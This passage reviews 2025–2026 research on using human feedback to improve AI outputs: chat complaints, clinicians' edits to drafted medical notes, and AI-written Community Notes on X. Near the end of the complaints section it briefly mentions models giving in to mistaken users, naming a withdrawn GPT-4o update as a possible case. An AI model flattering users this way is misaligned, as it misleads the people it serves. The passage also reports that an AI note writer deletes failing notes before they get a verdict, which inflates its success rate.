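For each of 1,000 complaints per collection, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers, one using the original answer and the complaint, and the other using only the request. On the LMSYS data, a reward model ranked the answer that used the complaint above the original 89% of the time, compared with 81% for the answer that used only the request. But when the reward model compared the two new answers directly, it ranked the one that used the complaint higher only 48% of the time. That fell to 19% when the reward model was given the request without the complaint.

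Liu, Zhang and Choi then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 new answers of each kind. On MT-Bench's short questions, training on answers that used complaints gave higher scores than training on answers from scratch in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it gave lower scores in all four, with the largest drop from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely.

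### Planted errors and real complaints

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that complaints do help and that the usual tests fail to measure the benefit. Their comparison is also fairer to feedback, because both rewrites start from the same faulty answer and only one uses the feedback. In the 2025 study, the rewrite with feedback may have been held back because it started from a weaker model's text, while the competing answer was written from scratch.

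For their controlled test, they took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them. There were four kinds of error:

- swapping a cause and its effect
- deleting a crucial detail
- replacing a name with a related but wrong one
- reversing a logical condition

In one example, deleting a detail makes a database command remove every account instead of only the inactive ones. Human annotators checked 64 of the altered answers and confirmed that 92.2% were wrong. Gemini also wrote simulated user feedback that explained how to fix each error.

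The real complaints came from English conversations in ShareLM, a collection of public chat logs. A Qwen model found and classified the feedback, and the researchers dropped the praise. Gemini 3 Flash then removed complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. It kept 47.9% of the complaints, which it classified as relevant to anyone with the same request. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%.

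A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) rewrote the faulty answers with and without feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each rewrite had fixed the problem. In a separate test, the same judge saw only the request and the two rewrites and chose the better one. The last column gives the share of cases in which the judge chose the rewrite with feedback when only that rewrite had fixed the problem.

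| Faulty answers | Rewriting model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only fixed rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped both models on both kinds of data. (Another table in the study shows the small model rising from 49.2% to 80.8% on planted errors, which would be a gain of 32 points instead of 35.) Less specific feedback also helped. With feedback that identified the problem but not the solution, the large model fixed 92.8% of the planted errors and the small one 65.9%. With feedback that indicated only that there was a problem, they fixed 89.7% and 59.5%.

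The planted errors are good evidence that correct, specific feedback works, but they don't show how often users give such feedback, because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback on it.

The real conversations test that more directly, but the measurement is weaker because the judge agreed poorly with human annotators on them (kappa of 0.24). Random mistakes by the judge probably don't explain the gains, because they would favor the rewrite without feedback about as often as the one with it. For the large model, the reported figures imply that only the rewrite without feedback succeeded in about 25 of 1,000 cases, while only the rewrite with feedback succeeded in 215. However, a consistent bias could explain part of the gap if the judge gives credit for any change that responds to the complaint.

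### Why the judge missed the corrections

Given an original answer and a nearly identical copy with a planted error, the judge chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. Two rewrites can differ in many ways, and the large model's rewrites without feedback contained more changes to tone, length and layout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think these changes distracted the judge from the remaining error.

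The judge may also lack the knowledge that the rewriting model lacked. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's rewrites, it chose the correct one 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix by itself, but 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. Developers who use the same model to write and select answers are therefore likely to miss some of the most valuable corrections.

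The 34% figure for real conversations should be read with more caution. It counts ties as failures, so the judge didn't necessarily prefer the faulty rewrite in the other 66% of cases. Human annotators also often disagreed with the verdicts it relies on. If the complaint concerned something the request didn't mention, a judge that saw only the request couldn't know which rewrite the user wanted.

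The reply doesn't fully explain the earlier result either, since the reward model in the 2025 study rated the rewrites with feedback no higher even when it was given the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train a model on the rewrites, so the poor WildBench results after training still stand. The two studies are compatible if complaints help correct the current answer but make unreliable training data without careful filtering.

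Neither study tests whether the user was right, so a rewrite that gives in to a mistaken user would count as addressing the feedback. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update might have given in this way. Chat logs also contain no corrections from people who believed a false answer, or from those who spotted an error but closed the window.

### Clinicians' edits to draft notes

Doctors have a stronger reason to check a model's output. Some now use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note, which they edit before it enters the patient's record. The software can store both the draft and the edited note, which gives the developer expert corrections at no extra cost.

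In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied such edits from 30,000 appointments in more than 50 specialties. The data came from a product for drafting notes, and the researchers all had ties to Abridge AI, a company in this field. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. Such a change may well be true, as when a doctor adds a test result that arrived after the appointment. But training on such additions risks teaching the model to invent similar details, as with the biographies in *FLAME*.

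The appointment data were private, so the researchers tested this risk on public hospital records. Three small models wrote summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each one to bring its content and style closer to the summary a clinician had written. The edits are therefore partly artificial, although the facts they add come from clinicians. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits, and a majority found every one reasonable.

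Each model then trained on the edited versions of its own summaries. Its new summaries matched the clinicians' more closely but had less support in the patient's earlier notes. The table shows the average accuracy score on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Before training | After training on unfiltered edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 3.39 | 1.94 |
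| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 2.92 | 1.95 |

To filter the edits, GPT-5.5 split each pair of summaries into individual changes and checked each change against the earlier notes. A program then reversed the changes that the notes didn't support. After training on these filtered edits, the models still covered more of what clinicians considered important, with little or no loss of factual consistency. Qwen's summaries grew from 109 to 220 words on average, so shorter summaries don't explain its consistency.

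Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight of them, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on unfiltered edits. The model trained on filtered edits wrote summaries at least as well supported as the original model's in nine cases. The sample is small, but the difference is large and agrees with the automatic scores.

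A stricter filter also removed edits that seemed to reflect one clinician's preferences, such as bullet points or a particular abbreviation. It did less well in the human comparison, where the new summary was at least as well supported in only six cases. The labels may be part of the reason, because GPT-5.5's labels for which edits were personal matched those of nurse practitioners only 52% of the time. Its labels for whether the notes supported an edit matched those of clinicians 78% of the time on the Gemma summaries.

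Some useful edits change only how certain a claim sounds. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that clinicians who replaced part of a draft added cautious wording more often than they removed it. Changing "has pneumonia" to "may have pneumonia" corrects a claim that is too strong, and a developer who treated the edit as stylistic would lose that correction.

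Stored edits don't show which sentences the doctor checked. A busy doctor may approve a false statement without reading it, and the statement then counts as correct when a model is trained on the approved note. Having a second clinician check a random sample of unedited sentences would show how often this happens.

### AI-written Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers add short notes with sources to posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to the public if enough people with different points of view find it helpful. AI programs have also been able to write notes since September 2025. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, argued for letting both people and AI write notes, as long as people continue to decide which ones appear.

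Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at SpaceXAI, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Anyone can run an AI writer, but it must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links and at least 98% must not be abusive. A model trained on earlier ratings also checks whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinions. A working link doesn't prove that the source supports the note, so these checks do little to establish accuracy.

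After that, the number of notes an AI writer can publish depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The calculation leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict yet.

The AI writer that proposes the most notes is SpaceXAI's own, the Community Writer. For each post, two versions of Grok research the claim and each write up to three notes. A model trained on people's past ratings picks the best note from each set, and other models reject notes that seem unnecessary or poorly sourced. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that people rated helpful enough to show, while using only 22% of the ratings.

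A simple majority vote would let one political side promote its favourite notes. X instead estimates how each person tends to rate and uses roughly this formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose the overall average is 0.6, everyone is equally lenient, and left-leaning and right-leaning raters have viewpoints of −1 and +1. If left-leaning raters give one note 1.0 on average and right-leaning raters give it 0.2, a slant of −0.4 explains the whole difference and the note's helpfulness is 0. If both groups give another note 0.8, its slant is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.2. If 90% of the first note's raters lean left, its average rating is 0.92, but the second note still ranks higher. The real calculation also pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings.

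### Revising notes from raters' comments

Once a note from the Community Writer has three ratings, a program checks every minute whether the note is likely to fail and deletes it if so. The Community Writer also tries again after one hour and three hours if a note hasn't succeeded. In June it drafted revisions for 35,993 posts, but its filters let through revisions for only 1,363 of them, and raters found notes on 78 of these posts helpful. These attempts mostly repeat the original writing process and don't use raters' written comments.

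In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which uses written feedback more directly. An experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and other contributors rate it and can suggest changes. The system then decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts.

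Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact, added context or criticised a source. It rarely adopted opinions about whether the post needed a note. Notes generally became more helpful as contributors suggested changes, although some versions were worse than the one before. Suggestions that challenged the note's main claim improved notes the most, especially when they came from more active contributors.

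The analysis of which suggestions helped most covers only 285 of the roughly 8,500 revisions implied by the totals. The others lacked a helpfulness score for both versions or included no adopted suggestion. Some of the improvement in later versions may also come from new evidence about the story rather than from people's suggestions.

Collaborative Notes still reach the public less often than notes written only by people or only by AI. Too few people take part, and a version needs at least five ratings before X can score it. Each revision needs its own ratings, which makes the shortage worse.

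### Helpful notes and accurate notes

The evidence on AI-written notes mostly concerns whether people find them helpful. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined were entirely accurate, but those notes were about COVID-19 and vaccines, and the study appeared in 2024, before AI writers joined. The 97% figure therefore can't be used as an accuracy rate for AI-written notes.

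Even on helpfulness, the comparison with human writers depends on the method. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. Among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. But AI writers mostly worked on posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about any post. The success rate also favours any writer that deletes its failing notes before they get a verdict, as the Community Writer does.

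Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes, but the AI notes usually arrived later and so received fewer ratings. To make a fairer comparison, the researchers recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had a slightly higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 against 0.18.

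Raters of all political groups rated the AI notes more positively on average, though the difference was smallest among those on the right. They also tended to consider the AI notes more neutral and better sourced. Notes with these qualities may be more likely to be accurate, but they can still be wrong.

Agreement between opposing sides also doesn't prove that a note is true, since both can share a mistake. A correct note can stay hidden because only one side accepts it, and this problem is more visible in the data. Columbia Journalism Review reports that most notes never appear, and that the system fails on divisive topics because people with different opinions often don't agree that a post is misleading. Training an AI writer on past ratings may teach it to avoid these topics.
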